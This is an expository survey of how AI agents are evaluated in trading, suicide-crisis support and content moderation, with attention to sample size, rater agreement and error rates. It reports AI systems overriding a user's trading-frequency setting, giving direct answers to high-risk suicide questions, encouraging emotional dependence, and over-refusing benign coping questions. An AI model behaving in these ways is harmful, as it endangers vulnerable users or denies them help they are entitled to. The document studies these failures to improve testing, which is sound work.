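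Barton and colleagues retracted three of their own findings. One was an apparent opportunity to profit from delayed prices, which turned out to be a timestamp error. The other two were claims that a certain group of agents was the only profitable one. These claims failed when the team checked which days the agents had traded, because agents active on different days face different markets.

In another case, a p-value recalculated repeatedly as data arrived went from 0.0067 to 0.19 and then to 0.0277. Stopping at the first value would have given a strong result to report, but stopping at the second would have given none.

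Outside readers can't check all of this, because the raw DXAP records identify users and only summaries are public. DX Research Group also has a commercial interest in concluding that developers should improve the software around a model and train models on trading records like its own. It had less to gain from reporting that its agents lose money. The DXAP results may be too favourable, since the simulated accounts paid no funding charges and always traded at the displayed price.

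### A replay of 416 scenarios

Barton and colleagues also compared three models by replaying 416 situations that their agents had faced over seven days. For each decision they calculated the regret, or how far the outcome fell short of the best achievable. The three models' average regret was almost identical, at 2.63% to 2.64%. The smallest p-value for a difference from the leading model was 0.46.

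In a separate version, the models had to make a trade and saw each situation three times. Claude Fable 5 changed which asset it chose, or whether it bet on a rise or a fall, in 35% of cases. Two Qwen 3.7 models did so in about 90% to 95%. The changes did not measurably worsen results, because the models' picks were about as good as random ones whether they changed or not. A client might still prefer the more consistent model because its behaviour is easier to predict.

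The 416 situations come from only seven days, so they amount to fewer than 416 independent observations. The replay measures consistency well, but it is weak evidence that the three models would make equally good decisions in a different week. It also cannot show what would have happened if a model's earlier choices had left it with a different portfolio.

### Public contests and benchmarks

Alpha Arena, a contest run by the research company Nof1, gives AI models real money to trade and publishes the results. In its first season, six models received $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency futures for 17 days in October and November 2025. Qwen3-Max gained 22% and DeepSeek v3.1 gained 5%, while the other four lost between 31% and 63%, according to Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026).

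Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* lists the short period and limited sample among the season's flaws, and warns that early successes may be luck. Nof1 did not intend a single run to identify a permanent best model.

Season 1.5, the latest completed season, moved to tokens that track American technology shares. Eight models each traded under four sets of conditions for about two weeks from 20 November 2025. Only six of the 32 results were profitable, and the models together lost about a third of their money. All 32 results came from the same two weeks, so they are not independent tests.

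Grok 4.20 had the best result, gaining 35% when it could see its rivals' performance. Over all four conditions it gained 12%. It made 158 trades in its best contest, while Qwen made 1,418 under the same instructions. Qwen had won the first season with only 43 trades. Such large differences in how models trade are informative even when their profits are not, although the two seasons used different assets and rules.

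Season 2 had not started by 27 November 2026, according to Sina. Other contests give similar results. ThinkAdvisor reports that the blog Flat Circle followed 11 of them and that the median model made money in only two. Agreement between contests is better evidence than one contest's ranking if the contests cover different periods. Jim Moran, who writes the blog, still considers most of the contests too short and noisy for firm conclusions.

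In *STOCKBENCH*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025) tested 13 models on 20 large American companies over 82 trading days, from March to June 2025. They chose a period after the models' training data ended and ran each model three times. Average returns ranged from −2.8% to 2.5%, while investing equally in all 20 companies and holding the shares returned 0.4%. Eight of the 13 models beat this simple strategy, although the abstract concludes that most models struggle to do so.

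Neither reading is secure, because the choice of shares mattered more than the choice of model. Kimi-K2 lost 4.6% with a list of five companies and gained 3.2% with a list of ten. GPT-OSS-120B went from a loss of 5.7% to a gain of 2.5%. These changes of about 8 points are larger than the 5.3-point gap between the best and worst models on the main list. Repeated runs didn't reveal the effect of the list. Kimi-K2's returns with five companies had a standard deviation of only 0.7 points between runs.

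Longer tests have weakened several earlier claims. *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that published studies of trading agents often covered less than a year and fewer than ten shares. One study covered three shares for three months. The team built a testing system called FINSABER and used it to re-test two agents, FinMem and FinAgent.

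FinMem's developers reported a 62% gain on Tesla shares over six months in which holding the shares lost 20%. When Li and colleagues tested FinMem over the same six months, it returned 20% with one language model and 5% with another. From 2004 to 2024, the two agents had clearly higher annual returns than the alternatives only on Tesla, one of the four shares tested.

Those four shares were also a favourable choice, because we now know that Tesla, Netflix, Amazon and Microsoft did well. To avoid survivorship bias, which comes from leaving out companies that failed, Li and colleagues also picked shares at random from historical lists that included companies since removed from the stock exchange. Buying and holding these shares had a Sharpe ratio of 0.32, compared with 0.09 for FinAgent and −0.25 for FinMem. The agents tended to be too cautious in rising markets and too aggressive in falling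 ones. The language models' training data probably covered much of this period, which should have helped them, so leakage is unlikely to explain their poor results.

*Who Should Be on the Panel?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoided leakage by testing agents over a shorter period, in 2025, with a model whose training data ended in June 2024. The test used FINSABER's rules and eight shares. The paper's own system gained 16.1% on average and the best earlier agent gained 7.9%, but buying and holding gained 21.3%. On every share, the paper's system had a smaller maximum loss than buying and holding.

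All eight shares rose that year. An agent that randomly kept part of its money in cash would also tend to have lower returns and smaller losses, so the smaller losses alone don't demonstrate skill. The system's returns held up better than the earlier agents' in the first half of the year, which included a sharp fall in April. That result is more promising, but it covers only one sharp fall.

### What short tests can measure

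Profit depends on what prices do after the agent acts, but many other things a client cares about depend only on the agent's own decisions and take much less time to measure. Barton and colleagues note that a day can be enough to see which assets agents prefer, while measuring profit takes weeks or longer.

DXAP showed each agent the three assets with the biggest gains, among other short lists. In the study's clearest result, agents chose the third-ranked asset 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which was not displayed (95% interval 1.49 to 2.06). The two assets had similar market conditions, and the main difference between them was whether agents saw them on the screen.

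Leverage was just as easy to measure. Barton and colleagues sorted 6,400 positions into six groups by how volatile the asset had been. Average volatility was 5.7 times as high in the top group as in the bottom one, but the median leverage was 5.0 in every group. A competent trader would usually take smaller positions when prices are more volatile. Asking agents to state how far the price could move before the exchange closed their position didn't make them take smaller positions.

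DXAP's users could set how often an agent should trade, but agents often traded more than that when the user's written strategy called for it. In DX Terminal Pro, agents usually followed the setting over the written strategy. A tester could check for this problem in an afternoon by giving agents a setting and a strategy that conflict.

Short tests can also isolate the cost of executing trades. Xue compared a simulator that filled every order immediately with one that added delays and higher costs. Xue replayed recorded decisions through both simulators rather than running each model again under the second, because the models made the same sequence of decisions in only 19.8% of 450 pairs. The delays and higher costs reduced the total return by 1.7 percentage points, from a baseline of 16.4%, with an interval of 1.2 to 2.3 points. One model appeared almost unaffected by higher costs because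 it barely traded, so testers should report how active each agent was.

The market episode in the invented pilot suits this kind of test because the client's limit of selling at most a tenth of the shares in a day gives a clear right answer whatever the price does next. The testers could write 300 episodes, varying the company, the headline and the size of the price fall. If the agent kept to the limit in all of them, the testers could estimate by the rule of three that its breach rate on similar episodes is below about 1%. They would need to include crashes and false headlines, because an agent that keeps to the limit on quiet days may still break it when prices are falling fast.

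## Crisis support: rare failures, simulated users and clinical judgement

Evaluators can check a trading agent's log to see whether it broke a client's limit, but they can't tell from a log whether a chatbot gave a suicidal person the right reply. The worst replies are also rare. In response, researchers have often asked chatbots a short list of questions many times, though some now simulate whole conversations.

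### Thirty questions, asked 100 times each

In October 2024, McBain and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, put 30 questions about suicide to a ChatGPT, a Claude and a Gemini model. They asked each model every question 100 times, for a total of 9,000 answers. Thirteen clinicians had rated how much harm a direct answer to each question might do, on a five-level scale from very low to very high. Questions rated very low ask for things like national statistics.

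All three models declined the questions at the highest level, according to a review by Elbarbary, Alfudoul and colleagues (2026), *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* At the four lower levels, the odds of a direct answer did not differ significantly. 404 Media's *ChatGPT answered high risk questions about suicide new study finds* reports that the team accessed the models through cloud services for developers. The results therefore describe the models, not the apps that most people use.

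In March 2026, Cantor, Huang and colleagues repeated the test with newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta (*Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, 2026). They asked each model every question 100 times through its public app and 100 times through its application programming interface, which developers use to build their own products, and collected 30,000 answers. They classed an answer as direct if it gave specific information or guidance on the question, and as indirect if the chatbot refused, changed the subject or offered only a general safety message.

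| Risk level | Questions | Direct answers in apps | Direct answers through direct access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 6 | 4.6% | 24.8% |
| High | 5 | 48.4% | 80.1% |
| All levels | 30 | 62.2% | 77.4% |

A helpline that builds an agent on one of these models doesn't automatically get the app's safeguards. Cantor and colleagues used direct access without standing instructions, so a finished product's results would probably fall between the two columns.

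Newer models can also answer questions that earlier versions refused. The 2024 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google declined the questions at the highest level, but the companies' 2026 models, when accessed directly, gave direct answers to 21% of them.

Two of the 30 questions ask for advice on coping with suicidal thoughts, and a good reply would answer them directly. Grok's app never directly answered either in 200 attempts, which lowered its overall rate of direct answers and made it look more cautious. Cantor and colleagues therefore call directness a coarse measure of safety.

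### What 100 repetitions can hide

The averages at the highest risk level hide large differences between questions. Through direct access, three of the six questions produced all 743 direct answers, while the other three produced none in 1,500 attempts. In the apps, one question produced 125 of the 138 direct answers, and 83 of those came from Gemini's app.

Through direct access, Claude never answered three of the questions directly, and it answered the other three directly 90, 99 and 100 times out of 100. Its average of 48% is far from its rate on any single question. The margin of error would be about 4 percentage points if the 600 answers were independent, but it is about 55 points when calculated from the six question averages. That is too wide to predict how Claude would treat other questions at that level.

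A replication shows how this can affect a comparison. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) asked three GPT-5 models and Ash, a mental health support chatbot built by the company Slingshot AI, each of 30 questions 100 times. At the highest risk level, GPT-5.1 gave direct answers 13.7% of the time, compared with 0% for GPT-5 and 0.2% for GPT-5.2. Almost all of GPT-5.1's direct answers were to one question, which it answered directly 81 times in 100. It gave only one direct answer in 500 attempts at the other five questions at that level.

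Stamatis and colleagues compared GPT-5.1 with Ash using a chi-square test, which treats every answer as an independent observation. Their figures imply 82 direct answers in 600 for GPT-5.1 and 1 in 600 for Ash, which gives a p-value far below one in a billion. But if the question is the unit of analysis, there are only six pairs to compare, and the two systems differ by almost nothing in five of them. A paired *t*-test on the question averages gives a p-value of about 0.36.

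Both calculations are useful. GPT-5.1 clearly differed from Ash on one question, and GPT-5.1's developer would want to fix that. Repeating the question also made the failure hard to miss, since a single run had about a 19% chance of producing an indirect answer and hiding it. But the results don't show that GPT-5.1 would answer other questions of this kind directly more often than Ash. Ash's low rates also partly reflect a general tendency to avoid direct answers. It directly answered only 5% of the questions at the very low level, while the GPT-5 models directly answered all of them.

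Cantor and colleagues used a model that lets questions differ. For a given question, chatbot and type of access, the probability *p* of a direct answer follows

log[*p*/(1 − *p*)] = β₀ + chatbot + access + risk level + *u*ⱼ

The term *u*ⱼ is question *j*'s own tendency to get a direct answer. Different risk levels contain different questions, so comparisons between levels become very uncertain once the model includes this term. For example, the odds of a direct answer at the low level were 3.6 times those at the very low level, with a 95% interval of 0.08 to 170.

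The comparison between apps and direct access is much more precise because it uses the same questions for both. The odds of a direct answer in an app were 0.09 times those through direct access, with an interval of 0.08 to 0.10. This interval is probably too narrow for a claim about other questions, because the model lets the overall rate of direct answers vary by question but holds the gap between the two kinds of access constant. The gap does vary, and for ChatGPT at the highest level it reverses, with 35 direct answers in the app and 1 through direct access.

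The overall direction still looks sound. With all five chatbots combined, eight of the 11 questions at the two highest levels got more direct answers through direct access than in the apps. One got slightly more in the apps, and two got none in either.

Classification errors can also distort a small rate. A language model classified the answers, and human coders checked 300 of them. At the highest level, the coders disagreed with the model on 3 of 60, or 5%, about the same as the 4.6% rate measured in the apps. But nearly all the direct answers were to one question, which random misclassification wouldn't produce, so that pattern is probably real.

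*Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues, 2026) collected about as many answers as the 30-question study but covered far more messages. It gave 2,046 user messages from public mental health datasets to five models, three times each, for a total of 30,690 answers. Several models responded fairly reliably to explicit disclosures, but all of them handled indirect or ambiguous signs of risk poorly, a weakness that a list of 30 direct questions could hardly have revealed.

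### Conversations with simulated users

Both studies tested only replies to single messages. Suppose a caller mentions losing his job, then says that nobody would miss him, and later that he has given away his dog. A sympathetic reply to each message could pass such a test, but an agent that never asks about suicide has failed him. An agent may also respond well at first, then stop encouraging the caller to get help once he refuses it.

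To test for these failures, researchers have a second language model play the caller. They give it a profile with an age, a history, a level of risk and a way of talking, and it responds to the chatbot. A third model usually judges the transcript. The results can be wrong if the simulated caller doesn't behave like a real one or the judge misreads the conversation.

Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, checked both for an earlier version of VERA-MH, an open-source safety test. All of them work for Spring Health, the mental health company that develops the test. They combined ten caller profiles, three chatbots and three models that played the callers to produce 90 conversations. Three clinicians rated each conversation on five dimensions, such as whether the chatbot noticed possible risk, asked about it and guided the caller to human help.

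The simulated callers often differed from their profiles. Clinicians' ratings of suicide risk matched the intended level 71.6% of the time, and in most mismatches the caller seemed less at risk than intended. How openly callers disclosed their risk matched the profile only 36.5% of the time, and picking one of the three disclosure levels at random would match a third of the time.

Risk is hardest to recognise in guarded callers. If simulated callers told to hold back are more open than intended, a chatbot can score well without facing these difficult cases, which is a serious problem for a test of risk detection. The clinicians found the callers' situations mostly realistic but their way of communicating only somewhat realistic, and some said the callers repeated themselves.

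The model judge did better, agreeing with the clinicians' consensus about as well as the clinicians agreed with each other. But each of the four models that Bentley and colleagues tried as judges missed between 15% and 23% of the behaviour that clinicians considered potentially very harmful. By GPT-4o's ratings, the chatbots failed to ask properly about suicide or safety in half of the conversations.

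### Larger simulations

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) used a wider range of simulated users. Its test, SIM-VAIL, combines five psychological vulnerabilities, such as depression or mania, with six things a person might want from a chatbot, such as reassurance or help with a risky plan. Each of the 30 resulting users talked to each of nine chatbots three times, for 810 conversations of up to ten turns.

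Concerning behaviour increased as conversations went on, most steeply with simulated callers who had mania or psychosis. Some of the increase may come from the design, because the callers were told to look for failures and a conversation ended once one occurred. This meant that many conversations were bound to end on a bad reply. The scores therefore don't estimate how often ordinary users meet such behaviour.

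Three repeats of each combination of profile and chatbot were enough for this test. About three-quarters of the variation in scores was between combinations, and the rest was between repeats. The average of three repeats had a reliability of 0.9, where 1 is perfect. However, the main significance tests measure differences between groups against the variation between repeats, so they support conclusions about these 30 profiles more firmly than conclusions about everyone with depression or mania.

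*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines how a teenager's reactions affect the chatbot. Clinicians wrote 106 scenarios, which the team expanded into 983 variants. When a chatbot suggests outside help, for example, the software copies the conversation so that the simulated teenager accepts in one copy and declines in the other. The comparison is paired because the two copies are identical up to that point, as when two agents face the same post. Testing 18 chatbots with two sets of instructions produced 32,555 conversations, about one for each combination of variant, chatbot and instructions.

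Without special instructions, chatbots' rate of encouraging emotional dependence, or failing to discourage it, rose by 17.6 percentage points when the teenager declined help. When the teenager pushed back after a refusal, failure rates rose by 11.8 points for giving a mental health diagnosis and by 9.7 points for medication advice. Instructions that gave the user's age and asked for extra care reduced the overall failure rate from 43.3% to 24.9%, but the rate of failing to respond to indirect signs of suicide risk stayed at 52%.

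These overall rates are higher than the chance of a failure in one conversation, because a chatbot fails a criterion in a scenario if it fails in any variant of that scenario, and more variants mean more chances to fail. Clinicians found the simulated teenagers mostly or very realistic, but no real teenagers checked them.

In a fourth test, *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) compared eight chatbots or chatbot characters directly. They simulated six people, each at two stages of a crisis: having suicidal thoughts and having a plan. Each chatbot or character had ten conversations with every simulated person at each stage. Recognising a crisis did not guarantee a safe response. Grok 4.3 recognised the risk in 85% of its conversations, but 82.5% of all its conversations contained at least five instances of harmful behaviour. Claude Sonnet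 5 had the lowest share of such conversations, at 10%. A single language model judged the conversations. Six experts reviewed the definitions it used but did not check its verdicts.

| Study | Situations | Chatbots | Runs of each combination | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bentley and colleagues | 10 profiles | 3 | 3, each with a different model as the caller | 90 |
| Weilnhammer and colleagues | 30 profiles | 9 | 3 | 810 |
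| Liao and colleagues | 6 profiles at 2 stages | 8 | 10 | 960 |
| Mock and colleagues | 106 scenarios in 983 variants | 18, with 2 sets of instructions | About 1 | 32,555 |

For a claim about callers in general, the number of situations matters more than the number of conversations. By that standard, Mock and colleagues have the strongest design of the four for claims about teenagers. The invented pilot has only four callers, so it covers fewer situations than any of them.

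### When clinicians disagree

All of these scores depend on clinicians' judgement, either directly or through a model that researchers compared with clinicians. Clinicians don't always agree on what makes a good reply. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot replies on eight factors, using the same detailed scoring guide. Agreement, measured by the intraclass correlation, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, below the minimum of 0.40 that researchers usually want.

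The psychiatrists disagreed most about replies on suicide and self-harm, and their average ratings differed by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. Interviews suggested they disagreed because one put safety first, another cared most about keeping the person engaged, and the third paid particular attention to culture. For example, the first might approve of a reply that immediately gives a crisis number, while the second might see it as a way of ending the conversation.

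More raters could reduce random disagreement. With an intraclass correlation of 0.2 for a single psychiatrist, the average of 16 would have a reliability of 0.8. Jafari and colleagues argue against averaging here because it would combine different clinical approaches into a compromise that none of the raters holds.

The clinicians who rated the VERA-MH conversations agreed much more, with a score of 0.77 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This may be partly because they all worked for one company, trained together and received feedback between batches. It may also have helped that they answered 30 specific questions about each conversation, such as whether the chatbot gave a crisis resource, instead of rating broad qualities from 1 to 5. Some of the difference may also come from the two measures of agreement, which are not directly comparable.

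A detailed checklist can make clinicians consistent even if the checklist is wrong. The three clinicians had such a checklist and were still unanimous on only three-quarters of their ratings. In 27.5% of the disagreements between two clinicians, one chose the best category and the other the most harmful. If three clinicians judged the invented pilot's four callers and had a 75% chance of being unanimous on each, they would be unanimous on all four only about a third of the time. Whether the agent passed with three callers or all four could easily depend on who was judging.

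Agreement between a model and clinicians needs the same caution. Weilnhammer and colleagues had 27 clinicians rate individual replies and found a correlation of 0.49 between the model judge and a clinician, compared with 0.41 between two clinicians. The model judge agreed with a clinician at least as well as another clinician did, but this is a low standard because the clinicians agreed only moderately with each other. Even with thousands of conversations, an agent that scores 92% on such a test isn't clearly better than one that scores 88% if a different group of clinicians would have set a different threshold for an acceptable reply.

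### An audit of 20,000 real conversations

Real conversations avoid the problem of unrealistic callers. Stamatis and colleagues describe a case that few testers would have thought to write, in which a user of the chatbot Ash had invented a code where shapes stood for self-harm and suicidal thoughts and colours showed how serious they were. When the user later wrote only in code, Ash's separate safety classifier missed it, but the chatbot interpreted it correctly and offered crisis resources.

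The team audited 20,000 conversations with Ash, half from September 2025 and half from December, all from users who had agreed to share them. Four of the six researchers work for Slingshot AI. The transcripts are private, so outsiders can't repeat the audit.

Ash has two safeguards. The chatbot can offer crisis resources, and the classifier can display a banner with the same information. In the audit, a language model read every conversation four times and flagged possible suicide risk or self-harm. The team counted a flagged conversation as handled if the classifier had already caught it, and psychologists read the other flagged conversations.

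| Step | September | December | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations sampled | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Flagged by the model | 576 | 224 | 800 |
| Caught by the classifier | 300 | 156 | 456 |
| Read by psychologists | 276 | 68 | 344 |
| Confirmed as real cases | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| No crisis resources given | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The three failures all involved self-harm without suicidal intent. They can produce very different rates, depending on the denominator:

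- Of all 20,000 conversations, 0.015% were known failures. Most of these conversations contained no sign of risk, so the figure is low partly because the agent had nothing to handle.
- Of the 800 flagged conversations, 0.38% were failures. This group includes false alarms, since the psychologists found no risk in 264 of the 344 they read.
- Of the 80 confirmed cases that the classifier had missed, 3.75% were failures. This measures how often the chatbot also failed when the classifier did, and with so few cases the 95% interval runs from 0.8% to 10.6%.

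A helpline would want to know the share of people at risk who received no crisis resources, which none of these rates quite measures. If all 456 conversations the classifier caught were real cases, the known failures would be 3 out of 536, or 0.56%. The psychologists did not read those 456, so some may have been false alarms, which would make the rate higher.

Stamatis and colleagues call their rate a lower bound because the psychologists read only part of the sample. Nobody checked the 19,200 conversations that the model had not flagged. If the model and Ash both missed a veiled reference to self-harm, the failure would not appear in the audit.

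Reading a random sample of the unflagged conversations would help. If psychologists read 3,000 and found no failures, the rule of three would put the failure rate among all unflagged conversations below about 0.1%. That would still allow for up to 19 failures in the 19,200, six times as many as the audit found.

The absence of failures in December is weak evidence of improvement. In September, a conversation was sent for review if at least one of four readings flagged it, but in December it took three. The stricter rule would tend to leave out ambiguous conversations, and the team describes all three September failures as borderline. The audit also found no missed cases of suicide risk, but the published figures don't separate suicide risk from self-harm among the 80 confirmed cases, so readers can't calculate an upper limit on the miss rate for suicide risk alone.

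### A safe reply and a better outcome

This kind of score can miss whether a conversation helped the user. In one of the audit's three failures, the user had felt an urge to self-harm, and Ash calmed the situation without giving a crisis number. The user later left feedback saying that the urge had gone away, but the audit still counted the conversation as a failure. It would have counted as a success if Ash had given the number, even if the user had left in despair.

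This doesn't make the rule a bad one, because a service can't know at the time which callers will be all right, and the feedback came from a single user. But following the rule every time doesn't show that an agent helps callers. Nor does refusing consistently, because a person who gets no answer may stop looking for help. Cantor and colleagues note that an indirect answer can also do harm if it offers no resources.

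There is little evidence about what happens to people after they use a chatbot. A review by Elbarbary and colleagues found 11 eligible studies of chatbots and suicide, only one of which was a completed randomised trial. In that trial, a small pilot in emergency departments, a specially designed chatbot improved the delivery of recommended care. In a survey of 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika, 3% said it had stopped their suicidal thoughts. The survey had no comparison group, and the reviewers rated its risk of bias as high.

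A trial could compare two agents by what happens to their callers. Suppose 2% of a helpline's callers would attempt suicide within six months, and a better agent would reduce this to 1%. With these invented rates, the trial would need about 2,300 people in each group, by the earlier power calculation. A large service could recruit that many quickly, but it would have to keep in touch with them for six months, and people in crisis often contact helplines anonymously. A smaller trial could measure distress after the conversation or whether callers went on to contact a person for help. These outcomes are more common, but an improvement in either would be only indirect evidence that the agent prevents suicide attempts.

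## Content moderation: rare violations, disputed labels and borderline posts

A moderation agent that removes posts just in case silences people who broke no rule, whereas a crisis agent usually does little harm by offering a helpline number to someone who doesn't need one. Wrongful removals and missed violations are both hard to estimate because violations are rare and reviewers often disagree about which posts are violations.

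### How rarity changes the meaning of an error rate

Suppose 1% of the posts on a platform break its rules. An agent removes 95% of violations (its sensitivity) and leaves up 95% of acceptable posts (its specificity). Out of 100,000 posts, it removes 950 of the 1,000 violations and 4,950 of the 99,000 acceptable posts, so only 16% of its 5,900 removals are correct.

Evaluators call this share precision, or positive predictive value, and often call sensitivity recall. If π is the prevalence of violations, *R* the recall and *S* the specificity, then

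precision = *R*π / [*R*π + (1 − *S*)(1 − π)]

| Posts that break a rule | Share of this agent's removals that are correct |
|---|---|
| 50% | 95% |
| 10% | 68% |
| 1% | 16% |
| 0.1% | 2% |

The agent would therefore have a precision of 95% on a test set that is half violations, but on the platform it would remove about five acceptable posts for every violation. The share of violations among reported posts is probably between those of the test set and the platform, because users tend to report posts that look like violations. To reach a precision of 90% on all posts with the same recall, the agent could remove only about 1 in 940 acceptable posts.

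Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is even less useful here. An agent that never removed anything would be 99% accurate, while the agent that catches nearly every violation is 95% accurate.

### Measuring both error rates

A random sample of 1,000 posts from this platform would contain about ten violations. If the agent caught nine of them, the exact 95% interval for its recall would run from 55% to almost 100%. Measuring a recall of about 80% to within 5 percentage points requires roughly 250 violations, which means labelling about 25,000 random posts. If two of the four posts in the invented pilot break a rule and the agent handles both correctly, it could still miss up to 78% of similar violations (one-sided 95% limit).

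Stratified sampling reduces the labelling work. The tester sorts posts into groups by how likely they are to break a rule, labels a random sample from each group, and weights each labelled post by the number of posts it represents. In an invented example, a simple classifier sorts a million posts into groups by risk, and reviewers label 1,000 from each group.

| Risk group | Posts | Weight | Violations in sample | Violations missed | Acceptable posts in sample | Wrongly removed |
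|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 20,000 | 20 | 350 | 35 | 650 | 65 |
| Medium | 80,000 | 80 | 25 | 5 | 975 | 20 |
| Low | 900,000 | 900 | 1 | 1 | 999 | 2 |

The agent misses an estimated 35 × 20 + 5 × 80 + 1 × 900 = 2,000 violations out of an estimated 9,900, or about 20%. Without the weights, the figure would be 41 out of 376, or 11%, because the sample contains too many obvious violations. The weights also lower the estimated rate of wrongful removals, from 3.3% of acceptable posts to 0.5%.

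One violation in the low-risk group accounts for nearly half of the estimated misses. If the reviewers had found none there, the estimated miss rate would have been 12%. If they had found two, both missed by the agent, it would have been 27%. Labelling more low-risk posts makes the estimate steadier, and with these numbers it would be most precise if about 70% of the labels went to that group. Leaving the group out would exclude every violation that the classifier doesn't recognise from the estimate.

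*Operationalizing content moderation “accuracy” in the Digital Services Act* (2023) recommends stratified sampling for measuring recall, because simple random sampling could burden companies too much. Meta uses stratified sampling to estimate the prevalence of some types of violation. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) describes a related method, in which a model's scores help determine each item's chance of selection and weighting corrects for the unequal chances.

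### How averages hide inconsistency

Most posts are easy, so two moderators can agree almost all the time and still treat difficult posts very differently. Suppose both remove the same 0.5% of posts, and each also removes another 0.5% that the other leaves up. They agree on 99% of all posts, but on only a third of the posts that at least one of them removes.

Cohen's kappa allows for this by comparing the observed agreement *p*ₒ with the agreement *p*ₑ that chance would produce:

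κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Two moderators who each removed 1% of posts at random would agree on 98.02% of all posts, so at that removal rate 99% agreement gives a kappa of only about 0.5.

High overall agreement between repeated runs of one agent can also hide inconsistency on borderline posts. If an agent decides 95% of posts the same way every time and is equally likely to remove or keep the other 5%, two runs will agree on 97.5% of posts overall but on only half of the borderline ones. Testers should therefore report consistency separately for a set of borderline posts. They can find such posts by looking for disagreement among human reviewers or other models. If they instead choose posts on which the agent's own decisions differed across a few runs, they will overstate its inconsistency, because some of those will be posts it usually decides the same way but happened to decide differently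 in those runs.

### Disagreement between models, training runs and policy wordings

*Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) compared seven systems that detect hate speech, including general language models and specialised moderation services. Each system scored about 1.34 million sentences, built from templates, on a scale from 0 to 1. The 958,500 hateful sentences combined 125 target groups with 55 hateful phrases and various calls to action.

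Average scores ranged from 0.51 for Google's Perspective API to 0.94 for Mistral's moderation service. For 98 of the 125 groups, the standard deviation between systems was above 0.2. The systems differed especially on sentences that combined praise with a slur, such as one that calls everyone in a group great but uses a slur to name the group. When the slur was racial, Claude 3.5 Sonnet usually scored these sentences near 1, while OpenAI's moderation service scored them near 0.

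Different scores don't always mean different decisions, because the services appeared to use different thresholds. OpenAI's flagged sentences scoring above about 0.40 and Mistral's those above about 0.629, so only OpenAI's would flag a sentence scoring 0.5 on both. The test is also less varied than its number of sentences suggests, since all the hateful ones reuse the same 55 phrases. The models are now old, and *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) notes the deprecation of Perspective API. But the results show that a platform's choice of system can decide whether a post stays up. If many platforms chose the same system, they would disagree less but share its mistakes.

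Retraining the same system can change its decisions too. In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) trained a small toxicity classifier 40 times, changing only the random seed, which affects the model's starting values and the order of the training examples. They kept the 35 versions that performed about as well as an existing model. About 30% of posts could receive either decision depending on the seed. The share was 38% for statements about race and 20% for misogynistic or misandrist ones. The versions sometimes disagreed even on posts that human annotators had judged unanimously.

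The 30% is the share of posts on which at least one of the 35 versions differs from the others, not the rate at which two versions disagree, so it tends to grow as researchers train more versions. If each version had an independent 2% chance of making the less common decision on each post, two versions would disagree on about 4% of posts, but all 35 would agree on only about half. Gomez and colleagues also chose datasets designed to be hard for classifiers. Their result matters most when a platform replaces its model, because many individual decisions can change even if average accuracy doesn't.

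Neither study measured how often one fixed system changes its decision when given the same post again. Fasching and Lelkes compared different systems, setting the temperature to 0 where they could, and Gomez and colleagues' versions were separately trained models.

Language models add another source of variation because they read the policy as part of their instructions. According to *Case as Judge* (2026), small changes in a policy's wording or presentation can change decisions on the same content, though it states this as background, not as a measured rate. *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?* (2025) found that giving a model a personality type also changed its hate speech labels, even at temperature 0. Malik, Sharma and colleagues found in *Who Speaks Matters* (2025) that signs of the speaker's ethnicity could reverse a classification, though less often with larger models.

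To measure the effect of wording, testers can write several versions of a rule, ask policy staff to confirm that they mean the same thing, and run the agent several times with each version on the same posts. Testers need the repeated runs to separate the effect of wording from ordinary variation between runs. If two wordings produce different decisions on 12% of borderline posts, but two runs with the same wording differ on 9%, most of the difference is ordinary variation.

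Models can also apply the same wording differently. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) tested two models, gemma4 and qwen3.5, using the full moderation policy of the social network Bluesky. The models cited similar rules when they reached the same decision but often cited different ones when they disagreed. Human annotators judged which model had made the better decision in these disagreements, but their agreement with each other was only fair (kappa = 0.27).

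### What accuracy means when annotators disagree

Most tests treat the majority label as correct. If 60% of all qualified annotators would say that a post breaks a rule, a panel of five still has a 32% chance of a majority saying that it doesn't. An agent that makes the same decision on the post in two tests with different panels could therefore be marked right in one and wrong in the other.

Careless labelling is a separate problem, and it can make an agent's measured recall too low. On the platform where 1% of posts are violations, suppose reviewers recognise every real violation but also mislabel 0.5% of acceptable posts as violations. A sample of 1,000 would then contain about 15 apparent violations, five of them false. The agent would correctly leave nearly all of those five up, but they would be counted as misses. Its measured recall would fall from 95% to about 65%. A second reviewer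 should therefore check every post that the first one marks as a violation, along with a sample of the rest.

Changes in labelling can also affect published figures. In Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram appears to rise from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributes the increase to changes in reviewers' training and workflow, which affected how they labelled the sample.

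When disagreement remains after careful labelling, testers can score the agent against the full distribution of human judgements instead of the majority. Let *q* be the share of annotators who consider a post a violation, and *p* the probability that the agent assigns to its being one. The average squared difference between *p* and the judgement of a randomly chosen annotator, coded as 1 or 0, is

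(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

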